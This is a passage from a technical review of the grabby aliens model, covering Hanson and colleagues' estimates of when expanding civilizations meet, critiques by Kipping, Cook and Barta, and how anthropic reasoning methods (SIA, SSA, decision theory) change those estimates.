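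If humanity is C, then 0.60 corresponds to 13.8 Gyr, the meeting comes at 13.8 × (0.85/0.60)³ = 39 Gyr, and the wait is about 25 Gyr. If humanity is A, the same meeting is 54 Gyr away, because A starts earlier and waits longer for the others. Both waits are far longer than the published ones because four candidates leave most of the line empty. With n = 6, the dates also bunch together, and half of all candidates fall in the last 4% of the time range.

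Halving both the frontier speed in this example and the distance between A and C would leave every date unchanged, except for the dates when A and C see each other. Changing k only stretches or shrinks the whole pattern, and our date fixes the scale. Hanson and colleagues could therefore explore everything the model can produce by varying only n.

### The published results

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations hold 40% to 50% of the universe today. This estimate averages over where our date could rank among the starting dates of all grabby civilizations. But with n = 6, the middle half of simulated civilizations start when others hold anywhere from 17% to 68% of space.

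They also estimate that each civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, assuming that civilizations stop when they meet and keep what they have. The distribution they plot is for frontiers moving at light speed. The number of galaxies is proportional to the cube of the speed, so at half the speed of light each civilization would hold an eighth as many. At the galaxy density they use, the range corresponds to spheres with radii of about 0.2 to 1.5 Gly.

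The published version of the paper gives detailed figures for two scenarios, one with n = 6 and frontiers moving at half the speed of light, and the other with n = 12 and frontiers moving at three-quarters the speed of light.

| | n = 6: 1st percentile | 25th | 75th | n = 12: 1st percentile | 25th | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date (Gyr after the Big Bang) | 8.99 | 15.25 | 21.24 | 10.20 | 13.46 | 16.02 |
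| Wait until the frontiers meet (Gyr) | 0.019 | 0.488 | 2.226 | 0.006 | 0.188 | 0.882 |
| Wait until another is visible (Gyr) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |

A quarter of the simulated civilizations with n = 6 meet another within about 490 million years of starting, and a quarter wait longer than 2.2 billion years. The headline range of 200 million to 2 billion years runs roughly from the lower quartile at n = 12 to the upper quartile at n = 6, so it leaves out about a quarter of the n = 12 cases at the low end and about a quarter of the n = 6 cases at the high end.

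The table includes every simulated civilization, with each wait counted from that civilization's own starting date, though Hanson and colleagues used only civilizations with an empty sky to convert model time into years. Many of the simulated civilizations start billions of years from now. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters can already see another when they begin, whereas we can't. The table describes a typical grabby civilization, so a forecast for one leaving Earth now needs a further calculation.

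### What moves the wait

Olson's bubble formula gives a rough version of that calculation. With the same power law, the expected number of frontiers that have reached a given place by time t grows as t^(n+1). Suppose others hold a share F of space today. The expected number so far is then X = −ln(1 − F), and the median date on which the first frontier would reach Earth is

t_arrival = 13.8 × (1 + ln 2 / X)^(1/(n+1))

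The frontiers meet midway between now and t_arrival in conformal time. The table gives the resulting median wait.

| Power (n) | 10% of space held today | 45% held | 80% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 Gyr | 1.4 Gyr | 0.6 Gyr |
| 6 | 2.2 Gyr | 0.8 Gyr | 0.4 Gyr |
| 12 | 1.1 Gyr | 0.4 Gyr | 0.2 Gyr |

A higher n shortens the wait because new civilizations appear faster and the remaining space fills sooner. A smaller k also shortens it, because civilizations are more common and others hold more of space today. Over the ranges in the table, the share of space held today affects the wait more than n does. Nobody can observe that share, and the only evidence for it in the model is the date at which humanity appeared.

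The formula does not include the frontier speed, but the speed matters once we account for seeing no other civilizations in our sky. If frontiers move at nearly the speed of light, this empty sky is weak evidence and the table's estimates still hold. If they move at half the speed of light, it rules out every neighbor whose light should have arrived by now, including most of those that would have reached us soonest. With n = 6 and 45% of space held, the median wait then rises from 0.8 to about 1.7 Gyr. However, the chance of an empty sky in that case is only about 1.5%.

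The bubble formula, which Cook also uses, treats arrivals from different civilizations as independent. In the reply to Cook on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that the territories are not independent but doubts that the error is large. The formula and the simulation both put most waits between a few hundred million and a few billion years.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

**Our date as a random sample.** This assumption matters most because it is the model's only basis for estimating k, and so for estimating how common grabby civilizations are. The model cannot estimate k if humanity's date is unrepresentative or if there are no grabby civilizations for it to represent. The ranges Sandberg and colleagues give for the Drake equation allow civilizations to be so rare that none would ever meet.

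The model's website, Grabby Aliens, says that advanced aliens "really are out there" and that there is enough data to tell roughly when we will meet them. The paper supports a weaker claim, that if grabby civilizations explain why humanity appeared when it did, they are probably common enough for us to meet them within a few billion years.

The model is also least reliable if we are among the earliest civilizations to arise. Hanson and colleagues checked the power law against a more detailed calculation with changing star formation and a range of planet lifetimes. For an average rank, the power law is usually within a factor of two if n is at least 3 and planets can stay habitable for more than 50 Gyr. For an early rank it fits much worse, because most other civilizations then begin after the formation of suitable stars has started to decline. Hanson and colleagues therefore warn that the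 longest waits and the largest territories are less trustworthy.

Hanson and colleagues expect competition and the large-scale uniformity of the universe to push civilizations toward the same expansion speed. If speeds do vary, the fast civilizations matter most, because the volume a civilization fills in a given time is proportional to the cube of its speed.

Suppose half of all civilizations expand at 0.8 of light speed and half at 0.4. The fast half would account for about 89% of the frontiers that reach any given place. If an AI from Earth expanded half as fast as its nearest neighbor, the time until they met would be a third longer than if it matched the neighbor's speed, and they would meet a third of the way across the gap from Earth instead of halfway.

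The astronomer David Kipping objected in a video that the claim of near-light speed cannot be falsified. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that engineers will find out how fast we can travel long before we see anyone else. If they showed that near-light speeds were impossible, it would count against the model. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb considers the energy and shielding needed for such speeds unrealistic. Hanson replies in the same post that there are already promising designs for 15% of light speed, and that the high speed is an inference from the empty sky.

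**The simulation ignores galaxy clustering.** It gives every region the same chance of producing a civilization, but galaxies gather in groups and clusters, mainly on scales below about 100 million light-years. Most neighbors in the model are much farther apart than this, so clustering matters mainly for the shortest waits. For n = 6, the 1st percentile wait is 19 million years. Two civilizations that start at the same time and expand at half the speed of light meet after that wait if they began 19 million light-years apart, close enough for clustering to affect whether there is a neighbor. If civilizations arise mostly in large galaxies, and large galaxies sit close together, very early meetings may be more common than the table suggests.

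Hanson and colleagues reran the simulation with the universe growing as t^0.9 instead of their usual t^(2/3), and found that the main effect resembles that of a higher n. The change is small for someone in our position. With n = 6 and 45% of space held today, the formula above gives a median wait of 0.8 Gyr for t^(2/3) and 0.9 Gyr for t^0.9. The standard cosmological model also gives about 0.9 Gyr.

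The model doesn't cover what happens after civilizations meet, and its estimate of the meeting time doesn't depend on it. They could fight over territory or settle on a border. One suggestion is that a grabby civilization might destroy the universe by triggering a change in the vacuum that spreads at light speed, which would prevent new civilizations as effectively as occupying space does. The estimate of how many galaxies each civilization finally controls does depend on what happens after they meet, because it is based on the assumption that civilizations keep their territory.

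Hanson and colleagues call their model "plausibly over-simplified". They suggest adding delays before a civilization has its full effect on a region, speeds that depend on local resources, and territories that partly die out. But they warn that there may be no data to estimate the extra parameters.

### Recent work on the model

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills and colleagues have since argued that there may have been no hard steps. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) cites the work by Mills and colleagues as a reason to avoid the grabby model, since critics can dismiss the whole idea by attacking one assumption.

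In Kipping's alternative, the model of "artificial infections", each galaxy has a fixed chance per billion years of producing an infection, rather than a chance that follows a power law. This gives Olson's bubble formula with a constant appearance rate, plus a term for infections that begin in the galaxy being considered. That term matters only if infections hardly spread.

The model also needs an earliest date for infections to begin. The oldest known system of small rocky planets formed when the universe was about 2.8 Gyr old, and humans took 4.5 Gyr to appear on Earth, which gives a cautious date of 7.3 Gyr. Kipping considers a date of 4.5 Gyr more realistic, because nothing is known to have prevented rocky planets from forming very early.

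| Frontier speed | Earliest start | Galaxies per infection needed to fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 Gyr | 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 Gyr | 1 million |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 Gyr | 1 billion |

Kipping does not calculate a meeting time, but the formula implies one. If half the universe is full today and infections could begin at 4.5 Gyr, the median wait is about 1.3 Gyr at any speed, without accounting for the empty sky. The power law with n = 6 gives about 0.7 Gyr, also with half the universe full. Dropping hard steps therefore roughly doubles the wait, but it stays within the published range.

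Hard steps matter more for the claim that grabby civilizations exist. Without them, our date is not especially early, so no deadline is needed to explain it. Kipping's model is also very sensitive to the rate. Raising the rate tenfold takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full, and lowering it tenfold leaves it only 7% full. If the rate could be almost anything, it would rarely fall in that range, so a half-full universe looks like a coincidence. Hanson and colleagues avoid this problem only by assuming that our date is typical.

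*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a related objection. If grabby civilizations fill most regions and we live in one they have not reached, our surroundings are unusual. The paper argues that this is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same from everywhere on large scales. The tension seems mild when 40% to 50% of space is full, since filled and empty regions would then be mixed throughout the universe. It would be stronger at 99%, because we would live in one of the few remaining gaps. The paper adds that the idea could in principle be tested by searching distant regions instead of nearby ones.

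*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts the model's limits on how densely such civilizations can be spread but questions whether their territory would be visible. If it would not be, there is no longer evidence that they expand quickly, but the simulation's meeting times stay the same. Hanson and colleagues considered a similar case, in which territories look only slightly different from the space around them, and suggested that astronomers search for faint circular borders. These should be numerous and long if the civilizations expand slowly.

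### Quiet civilizations and the ratio R

Hanson and colleagues also use the model to estimate how many civilizations never expand, which they call quiet civilizations. They define R as the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one. R is the inverse of the transition fraction q, so if R is 1,000, one civilization in a thousand goes on to expand.

Multiplying the model's density of grabby civilizations by R gives the density of quiet ones. By the paper's count, the average galaxy has about 100 million stars and the Milky Way about 100 billion, so the Milky Way counts as a thousand average galaxies. If there is one grabby civilization for every ten million average galaxies, there is one for every 10,000 galaxies like ours. R would then have to be about 10,000 for our galaxy to have had even one quiet civilization besides us.

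The table lists the ratios needed to expect one quiet civilization when n = 6. The ratios in the last column are four or eight times smaller because slower grabby civilizations have to be more common to fill the same space. Our past light cone is all the places and times from which light could be reaching us now.

| To expect one quiet civilization | R must exceed, at light speed | R must exceed, at half light speed |
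|---|---|---|
| Active somewhere on our past light cone | 1,000 | 250 |
| Ever in our galaxy | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | 2.5 million |

The first and third rows assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years. With n = 6, only about one in 2,300 of the civilizations that have ever begun would have started within the last million years, so few would be active at once. This is why the ratio for one active now is so much higher than the ratio for one that ever existed. If civilizations lasted a tenth as long, R in those rows would have to be ten times higher.

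This is discouraging for radio searches, which mostly look for active civilizations in our own galaxy. If R were 10,000, the chance that another civilization is active here now would be less than one in a thousand. A lower ratio would be enough to expect an active civilization somewhere on the light cone, which reaches across billions of light-years, but most civilizations on it would be much too far away for us to notice ordinary radio signals. Searchers would have a better chance if civilizations left beacons that kept working after their builders had died out. If a beacon ran for a billion years, the ratio needed to expect one in our galaxy would be about the same as the ratio needed to expect that another civilization had ever existed here.

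A high R also means that humanity is less likely to become grabby. If we are a typical quiet civilization, our chance is about 1/R, whether we expand ourselves or an AI that displaces us does. Hanson and colleagues mention a Twitter poll by one of them in which the median answer for humanity was an R of about 2.5, or a 40% chance. At that ratio, quiet civilizations would be so rare that our galaxy would almost certainly never have had another.

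This argument is easy to reverse by mistake. Loeb took the paper to mean that our own chance of expanding is below one in 10,000. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that the figure applies only if our galaxy has had another civilization. If it has had none, 10,000 is a rough upper limit on R, and our chance could be high. He adds that the paper does not estimate R.

Kipping's preferred explanation in the video leads to the opposite conclusion for searches. He suggests that intelligent life is fairly common on planets of Sun-like stars, that planets of red dwarfs cannot support creatures like us, and that aggressive expansion almost never happens. Quiet civilizations could then be numerous, and the ratios in the table would not apply because they are based on a density of grabby civilizations that would be wrong. Hanson objects that, with about 10^24 stars in the observable universe, the chance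 of a civilization becoming visible would have to be extraordinarily small, even though rough engineering calculations already suggest that interstellar colonization is possible. He finds it easier to believe that life usually gets stuck at an early stage.

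## How the estimates change with the way we reason from our own existence

Hanson and colleagues estimate how common expanding civilizations are by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time. Other ways of reasoning from our own existence give very different estimates, even with the same physics. Some imply that an AI from Earth would almost certainly meet other civilizations, while others imply that there is probably nobody to meet.

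### One toy case, three methods

Suppose the universe is either crowded or sparse, and we initially think the two equally likely. A crowded universe produces 1,000 civilizations over its whole history. Of these, 20 match ours, meaning that they arise at the same date, on the same kind of planet and under an equally empty sky. A sparse universe produces 10 civilizations, and one of them matches ours. Every civilization has the same number of people.

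Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers. The crowded universe has 20 times as many observers who see what we see, so the odds are 20 to 1 in its favor, a probability of about 95%. The 980 civilizations that don't match ours don't affect these odds.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from a chosen group of observers who actually exist, called the reference class. If the class includes everyone, the chance of drawing a civilization that matches ours is 2% in the crowded universe and 10% in the sparse one. This moves the odds from even to 5 to 1 for the sparse universe, or 83%. But if the class includes only civilizations that match ours, every draw matches in both universes and the odds stay even.

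Another approach is to keep the two universes equally likely and use decision theory to choose how to act. People with identical evidence who reason identically will make the same choice, so in the crowded universe we are in effect choosing for 20 civilizations. Suppose each can give up one unit for a project that returns three units in the crowded universe and nothing in the sparse one. Someone who cares about the total accepts, because the gain of 40 units in the crowded universe outweighs the loss of one in the sparse universe. Someone who cares about the average per civilization declines, because the gain is only 0.04 and the loss is 0.1. Caring about totals leads to the same bets as SIA, and caring about averages leads to the same bets as SSA with the broad class.

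Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of this approach, anthropic decision theory, in 2011. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, can lead to the same bets, because our choice is evidence of what our copies choose. Causal decision theory counts only what our own act brings about, so it leaves out our copies' choices.

### Why SIA gives a narrow estimate

On its own, the self-indication assumption (SIA) would favor the most crowded universe possible. But our galaxy is empty, which limits how common expanding civilizations can be. If there were too many, one would take the galaxy before people like us could evolve. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) calculates where these two effects balance.

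Let X be the number of frontiers that we should expect to have reached any given place by now, so that the empty share of space is e^(−X), as in the bubble formula. If the frontier speed v and the transition fraction q stay fixed, the rate at which civilizations like ours begin is proportional to X. The number that arise in untouched galaxies today is therefore proportional to

X × e^(−X)

| Frontiers expected by now (X) | Space still empty | Civilizations like ours (peak = 100) |
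|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 25 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1 |
| 100 | practically none | practically none |

Olson initially treats every power of ten for the appearance rate as equally likely, so the last column also shows how much weight SIA gives to each row. Nearly all of that weight falls within about three powers of ten, however wide the starting range. The estimated rate is just below the rate at which civilizations become so common that people like us have nowhere left to evolve.

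After this update, the probability density for X is e^(−X), so every value of the empty share is equally likely. There is a 50% chance that other civilizations hold more than half of space today, and a 90% chance that they hold between 5% and 95%. These probabilities don't depend on the speed of expansion or the history of planet formation. With six hard steps, the formula behind the earlier table of waits gives a median of 0.7 Gyr until the frontiers meet, and an 80% chance that the wait is between 0.1 and 2.5 Gyr. This is close to Hanson and colleagues' range, although it doesn't assume that our date is typical.

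These figures assume only that nobody has reached us. SIA also predicts that we should be able to see 1/v³ − 1 expanding civilizations on average, where v is the speed of their frontiers as a fraction of the speed of light. That is seven at v = 0.5 and about one at v = 0.8. If a perfect search of the sky found none, the estimates would change as follows, again assuming six hard steps.

| Frontier speed (share of light speed) | Chance of at least one in view, before searching | Median share of space held today, after a perfect search finds none | Median wait until the frontiers meet, after that search |
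|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 8% | 2.9 Gyr |
| 0.8 | 49% | 30% | 1.4 Gyr |
| 0.99 | 3% | 49% | 0.7 Gyr |

Existing searches cover only nearby galaxies, so at half the speed of light the median wait is between 0.7 and 2.9 Gyr. Even if a perfect search found nothing, Olson's formula implies that only about 5% of space would stay empty forever at that speed.

Olson is wary of such a strong method. In one thought experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA keeps favoring the theory with the most observers even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. Here the empty galaxy keeps SIA from producing absurdly high numbers, but SIA still turns almost complete ignorance into a narrow estimate without any new astronomical data. Olson considers SIA the weakest part of the argument and would not be very surprised if SSA or another approach suited cosmology better.

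### What SIA would leave for an AI from Earth

A simulation published in 2019 estimates how much of the reachable universe would still be empty when an AI from Earth arrived. It starts from ranges close to the ones Sandberg and colleagues gave for the Drake equation, but with a much lower median for how often life begins. It assumes that civilizations take about 4.55 billion years to develop, plus or minus 1 billion, and expand at 80% of light speed. The calculation discards possible worlds in which another civilization would already have reached the Milky Way and weights the rest by how many copies of us they contain. It then follows the spread of civilizations from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old.

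On average, other civilizations take 95% of the reachable universe before the AI gets there. They need not hold that much today, because a frontier moving at 80% of light speed covers less than a tenth of its eventual volume in its first 10 Gyr, which gives others a long time to claim the rest.

On average, an AI expanding from Earth would reach 5% of the volume before any other civilization. If nothing ever expanded from Earth, other civilizations would eventually take about two-thirds of that 5%, and the rest would stay empty. Under different assumptions, their share ranges from about half to 80%. In the median world, the AI gets to only 0.5% of the volume first. The average is ten times higher because the AI gets much more in a few worlds where civilizations are sparse.

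The simulation's weak point is that it excludes only worlds where another civilization has already reached our galaxy. If we could be sure that no expanding civilization is visible anywhere, worlds with many civilizations would get less weight and the AI's share would rise.

### Lower speeds, and Grace's argument

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, apply SIA to the frontier speed v and the transition fraction q, which is the share of civilizations that expand. When v or q is small, more galaxies stay empty and people like us can evolve in them. Olson and Ord again treat every power of ten for the rate at which civilizations reach our stage as equally likely, and average over that rate. We should then divide our starting probability for each speed by v³ and for each value of q by q, and rescale so that the totals are one.

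The effect on speed is very large. Someone who begins undecided between 10% and 90% of light speed ends up 99.9% confident in 10%, because the slower speed leaves room for hundreds of times as many civilizations like ours. A failed search for other civilizations pushes the other way. If a survey could have detected a fraction F of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, and found none, the divisor becomes

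v³ + F × (1 − v³)

Confidence in the slower speed is still 98.5% when F is 1%. It falls to 63% when F is 50% and returns to the original 50% with a perfect survey. Olson and Ord leave open what value of F fits present data. F is probably small, since the best searches for altered galaxies reach only a few hundred million light-years.

They regard this as a testable prediction. If SIA is right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send a small craft to the stars at 20% of light speed, should run into unexpected difficulties. Success at much higher speeds would count against SIA more strongly than failure would count for it, because ambitious engineering projects often fail for ordinary reasons.

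In this calculation, slower expansion would not delay the first meeting unless we also account for the failed searches for other civilizations. The self-indication assumption (SIA) fixes the expected number of frontiers, X, so if civilizations expand more slowly, they must be more common and closer together.

The effect on q follows from a version of the argument that Katja Grace called "SIA doomsday" in 2010. Suppose there are two explanations for why expanding civilizations are rare. In one, only one planet in a million produces a civilization like ours, and every such civilization expands. In the other, every planet produces one, and only one civilization in a million expands. Both give the same number of expanding civilizations, but the second contains a million times as many civilizations at our stage. SIA therefore favors the second explanation by a million to one, so the main obstacle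 to expansion is probably still ahead of us.

With less extreme numbers, someone undecided between q = 50% and q = 1% would end up 98% confident in 1%. A failed search of the sky doesn't soften this update, because the search result depends only on the number of expanding civilizations, not on how many others don't expand. The update would be undone only if something from Earth began to expand. In Olson and Ord's calculation, our estimate of q would then return to its starting value, but too late to be useful.

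Olson and Ord describe the result as an increase in humanity's existential risk. Civilizations might fail to expand for harmless reasons, such as not wanting to, but if several independent obstacles could prevent expansion, the update makes each of them, including extinction, seem more likely to do so. However, an AI that destroyed humanity and then expanded would count as an expanding civilization, so Grace's argument makes that outcome less likely too. It raises the probability only of disasters after which nothing expands, including those in which an AI destroys its makers and then stays where it is or stops working.

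An AI that did leave Earth would have as many neighbors if q were lower. The rate of civilizations at our stage would rise to match, keeping the product of the two near the limit set by our empty galaxy.

### Cook's comparison of the methods

Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies SIA, SSA and the decision-theoretic approach to the same model. The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the transition fraction and the frontier speed. Cook uses three sets of starting guesses for these quantities, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily civilizations arise. The middle set has a median of about one civilization at our stage per volume the size of the observable universe. The evidence is when in cosmic history we exist, the 4.5 Gyr that evolution has taken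 on Earth, the roughly one billion years that Earth will remain habitable, and the absence of expanding civilizations in our sky.

The table gives the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe. For the decision-theoretic rows, the percentages are weights for making bets.

| Method | Optimistic start | Middle start | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
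| Decisions, caring about totals | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decisions, caring about averages | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The choice of method matters much more than the starting guesses. Under SIA, the pessimist and the optimist end up in the same place.

In the single world that Cook describes as fitting the evidence best, there are five hard steps with an average wait of 75 Gyr each, and planets around red dwarfs are uninhabitable. Expanding civilizations travel at 80% of light speed and already hold 22% of the universe. About 7,000 of them appear per volume the size of the observable universe, although only 2.5% of civilizations at our stage ever expand.

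This world fits best under both SIA and SSA, but the two methods give different answers about whether we live in one like it. SIA gives almost no weight to worlds with very few civilizations like ours. SSA considers only whether we are typical of the civilizations that exist, and we can be typical even in an almost empty universe. Since the starting guesses give a lot of weight to nearly empty universes, most of the probability stays there under SSA.

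For someone who cares about totals, the decision-theoretic approach, which Cook prefers, gives extra weight to sparser universes, because a choice made on Earth matters more if whatever expands from Earth ends up with a large territory. The world that deserves most weight has only about 150 expanding civilizations per observable universe, and the median wait until one becomes visible from Earth is 20 Gyr, compared with 1.5 Gyr in the best-fitting world. Grace's argument also no longer works. If q is low, there are more copies of us, but each copy's choices are less likely to affect the distant future, and the two effects cancel. In the world with the most weight, about 90% of civilizations at our stage go on to expand.

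A 2025 estimate uses these results to work out what share of Earth's potential territory other civilizations would take if nothing ever expanded from Earth. For someone who uses evidential decision theory and counts only exact copies, the share is 84% when read from Cook's published curves and 64% with the 2019 simulation. For someone who uses causal decision theory and ignores the copies, it is at most 50% with Cook's figures and at most 1% with the 2019 figures.

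The 84% comes from measuring areas on a graph, so the exact figure means little. It would rise if our choices were also evidence about civilizations that only resemble ours, or if another species on Earth could expand after humanity failed. It would fall if stars burned out before the other civilizations arrived.

### Why Cook and Hanson disagree

Cook's figure of 85% for being alone comes from SSA with a reference class of civilizations that have not expanded. Cook argues that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the same class, but they conclude that expanding civilizations are probably common enough to meet. Both accept that our date looks early if evolution needs many hard steps and some planets stay habitable for a very long time. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expanding civilizations set a deadline for others to appear. In Cook's model, a simpler explanation is that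 planets don't stay habitable for that long, which doesn't require other civilizations to exist.

Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues mistakenly mix two comparison groups. They estimate the number of hard steps, n, from how little of Earth's habitable time remains, which compares us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. They then judge how early we are by comparing us with civilizations on all planets, including those that last hundreds of times longer. According to Cook, using either group for both estimates gives less reason to expect aliens. If we use only planets like Earth, n is roughly 3 to 8, but we are not especially early, because nearly all of those planets will have produced their civilizations within about 50 Gyr. If we use all planets and some last very long, n is close to one.

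Numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose there are equal numbers of planets that stay habitable for 5.5 Gyr, like Earth, and for a longer time L. With n hard steps, the chance that a randomly chosen civilization arose 4.5 Gyr into the life of a short-lived planet is proportional to

n × 4.5^(n−1) / (5.5^n + L^n)

| Planets compared | Which fits our situation better? |
|---|---|
| Only those that last 5.5 Gyr | Six steps, by 2 to 1 |
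| Also those that last 100 Gyr, with no deadline | One step, by about 860,000 to 1 |
| Also those that last 100 Gyr, with a deadline that cuts them off after 10 Gyr | One step, by 6 to 1 |

If life on long-lived planets has all the time it needs to produce civilizations, nearly every civilization should be on one of those planets, and a high n makes our position on a short-lived planet almost impossible to explain. If civilizations must appear before a deadline, this objection to a high n nearly disappears.

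In the reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives two reasons why finding ourselves on a planet like Earth counts against long-lived planets. First, if the limit on habitable lifetimes is lower, there are fewer planets in total, so we are more likely to find ourselves on ours. Hanson calls this effect weak, since lowering the limit a hundredfold raises the probability only tenfold. Second, long-lived planets have an enormous advantage when evolution needs hard steps. This effect is strong, but a deadline cancels it. Cook's result that high n and long-lived planets are incompatible therefore applies to a universe without a deadline, and Hanson had already said that such a universe needs a low n or short-lived planets.

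Hanson also objects to Cook's starting guesses. Cook's median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 Gyr, while Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 Gyr. The medians for n in Cook's three sets are zero, one and three, which Hanson considers too low given the other evidence. Hanson argues that an analysis that gives so little weight to many steps and long lifetimes can't show that the two are incompatible.

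Cook tested a wider range of limits on planet lifetime, with a median of 500 Gyr and a 0.3% chance of a limit below 10 Gyr. The evidence raised that chance to 55%, and SSA still gave a 58% chance that we are alone. Hanson replies that about 60% of the probability in this result falls on universes with less than one grabby civilization per volume the size of the observable universe. He considers that far too few to set a deadline, so he does not think the result shows that a high n and long-lived planets are incompatible.

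The two disagree less than their headline results suggest. In another test, Cook began with broad, even ranges for every quantity and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 Gyr. The chance that we are alone was 59% given an empty sky, and 40% given only that we are not inside anyone's territory. Cook agrees that if we were certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life, we should expect to have expanding neighbors under SSA. The two mainly disagree about the prior probability that such planets can support advanced life, and about how often civilizations arise. Astronomers could settle the first question by finding out whether planets of red dwarfs are habitable.

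Hanson's reply does not defend the change of reference class directly, but a consistent calculation can use both how likely we are to find ourselves on a planet like Earth at all and when we should expect to appear on it. The table's formula does this, and with a deadline six steps are only slightly disfavored. Cook is right that our early date does not prove that aliens exist. The deadline remains a possible explanation, and how much weight it deserves depends on how common we thought civilizations were before we considered our early date.

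### Why are we not inside a grabby civilization?

Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, turns the grabby model's reasoning against it. The argument, in a draft paper, has four premises:

1. If we are a random sample of observers, observers on planets of yellow stars, like us, should not be a tiny minority.
2. If evolution has hard steps and red dwarf planets are habitable, observers around red dwarfs should vastly outnumber us.
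3. If grabby civilizations fill the universe early, observers around red dwarfs never get the chance to evolve.
4. If grabby civilizations contain observers, those observers should vastly outnumber us.

Red dwarfs make our position look improbable, and the deadline solves this by removing their inhabitants. But the deadline requires grabby civilizations, whose inhabitants make our position improbable again. Barta concludes that the model fails to explain our earliness, and considers the drawbacks of rejecting each premise.

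The simplest response to premise 1 is to give up the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Barta thinks this has drawbacks, because we would then have to accept that we are improbably early, and because SSA helps to explain other features of the universe. But under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our earliness is irrelevant because the estimate depends only on how many observers match us. The billions of observers inside grabby territory therefore don't affect it.

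A defender of SSA can instead restrict the reference class. *A simple model of grabby aliens* (Hanson, 2021) treats our date as a sample of the dates on which grabby civilizations begin, provided that we might become one. This excludes people born later in territory that a grabby civilization already holds. Barta replies that if we may exclude them because we know we aren't among them, we may also exclude the inhabitants of red dwarf planets, since we know that we orbit a yellow star. We would then be perfectly typical, and the model would have no early date to explain. This is a serious problem for any argument based on SSA, because there is no agreed rule for choosing the reference class.

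Rejecting premise 2, by denying that evolution has hard steps or that red dwarf planets are habitable, removes both the paradox and the reason for the grabby model. Rejecting premise 3 means assuming that grabby civilizations leave young planets alone to evolve. Nearly all of them would have to do this, and Barta says Hanson doubts they would.

Premise 4 fails if grabby civilizations contain no observers, and an expanding AI might contain none. Barta considers automated probes that spread without any population, civilizations that wipe out all observers, and expanders that act intelligently but have no conscious experience. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, an online post, similarly suggests that most civilizations may accidentally create an AI with its own goals early in their history, and that the AI then eliminates consciousness and uses the available energy for other ends. Most conscious beings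 would then live in young civilizations like ours.

This answer works only if expanding civilizations have almost no observers. Cook cites an estimate that the matter and energy in the Virgo supercluster could support 10^29 simulated human lives per second. A civilization that used 10^(−17) of that capacity for one second would simulate a trillion lives, more than the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. Even if consciousness disappeared gradually as a civilization expanded, the first stages of expansion could easily contain more observers than its whole earlier history.

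Barta's objection counts against any large, populated future, whether it comes from aliens or from Earth. If an AI from Earth filled an otherwise empty universe with observers, we would be just as unusual for having been born before the expansion. The objection is therefore a form of the doomsday argument, according to which our early position is evidence that few observers will come after us.

Cook's calculations include this wider class, labeled "SSA, all observers" in the earlier table. With the middle starting guesses, including observers inside grabby civilizations raises the chance that we are alone from 85% to 89%. It also shifts the estimate of v strongly toward low speeds, because slow civilizations produce fewer observers unlike us. Barta's objection changes little for someone who already uses SSA with Cook's starting guesses, but it matters more to Hanson's position, which depends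 on SSA with a narrow class.

Cook also considers the possibility that grabby civilizations run many simulations of young civilizations, perhaps to learn about neighbors they expect to meet. Most observers with experiences like ours would then be inside those simulations, which would make our position less unusual. If each civilization used a fixed share of its resources to run a representative sample of such simulations, SSA with all observers would give exactly the same results as SSA with only unexpanded civilizations.

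### Expected density under each method

To compare the methods, the table uses a volume the size of the affectable universe. Cook puts this volume at about 4.5% of the observable universe's, so the 7,000 civilizations in the best-fitting world become about 300. The figure for Hanson and colleagues assumes that each civilization ends up with a sphere at most 1.5 Gly in radius, the top of their range. The spacing is the cube root of the volume per civilization, counting all civilizations that ever begin.

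| Method | Expanding civilizations per affectable universe | Typical spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Cook's middle starting guess, before any update | Median below 0.05 | Too far apart to meet |
| SIA, Cook's best-fitting world | About 300 | 4 Gly |
| Decisions, caring about totals | About 40 | 8 Gly |
| Decisions, caring about averages | Most likely none | No neighbor in reach |
| SSA, all observers | Most likely none | No neighbor in reach |
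| SSA, unexpanded civilizations, Cook's starting guesses | Most likely none | No neighbor in reach |
| SSA, unexpanded civilizations, some planets habitable for at least 30 Gyr | Close to even odds between none and some | Not settled |
| Hanson and colleagues, our date typical and a deadline | More than 1,000 | 2.4 Gly or less |

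## What other answers to the Fermi paradox imply about meeting

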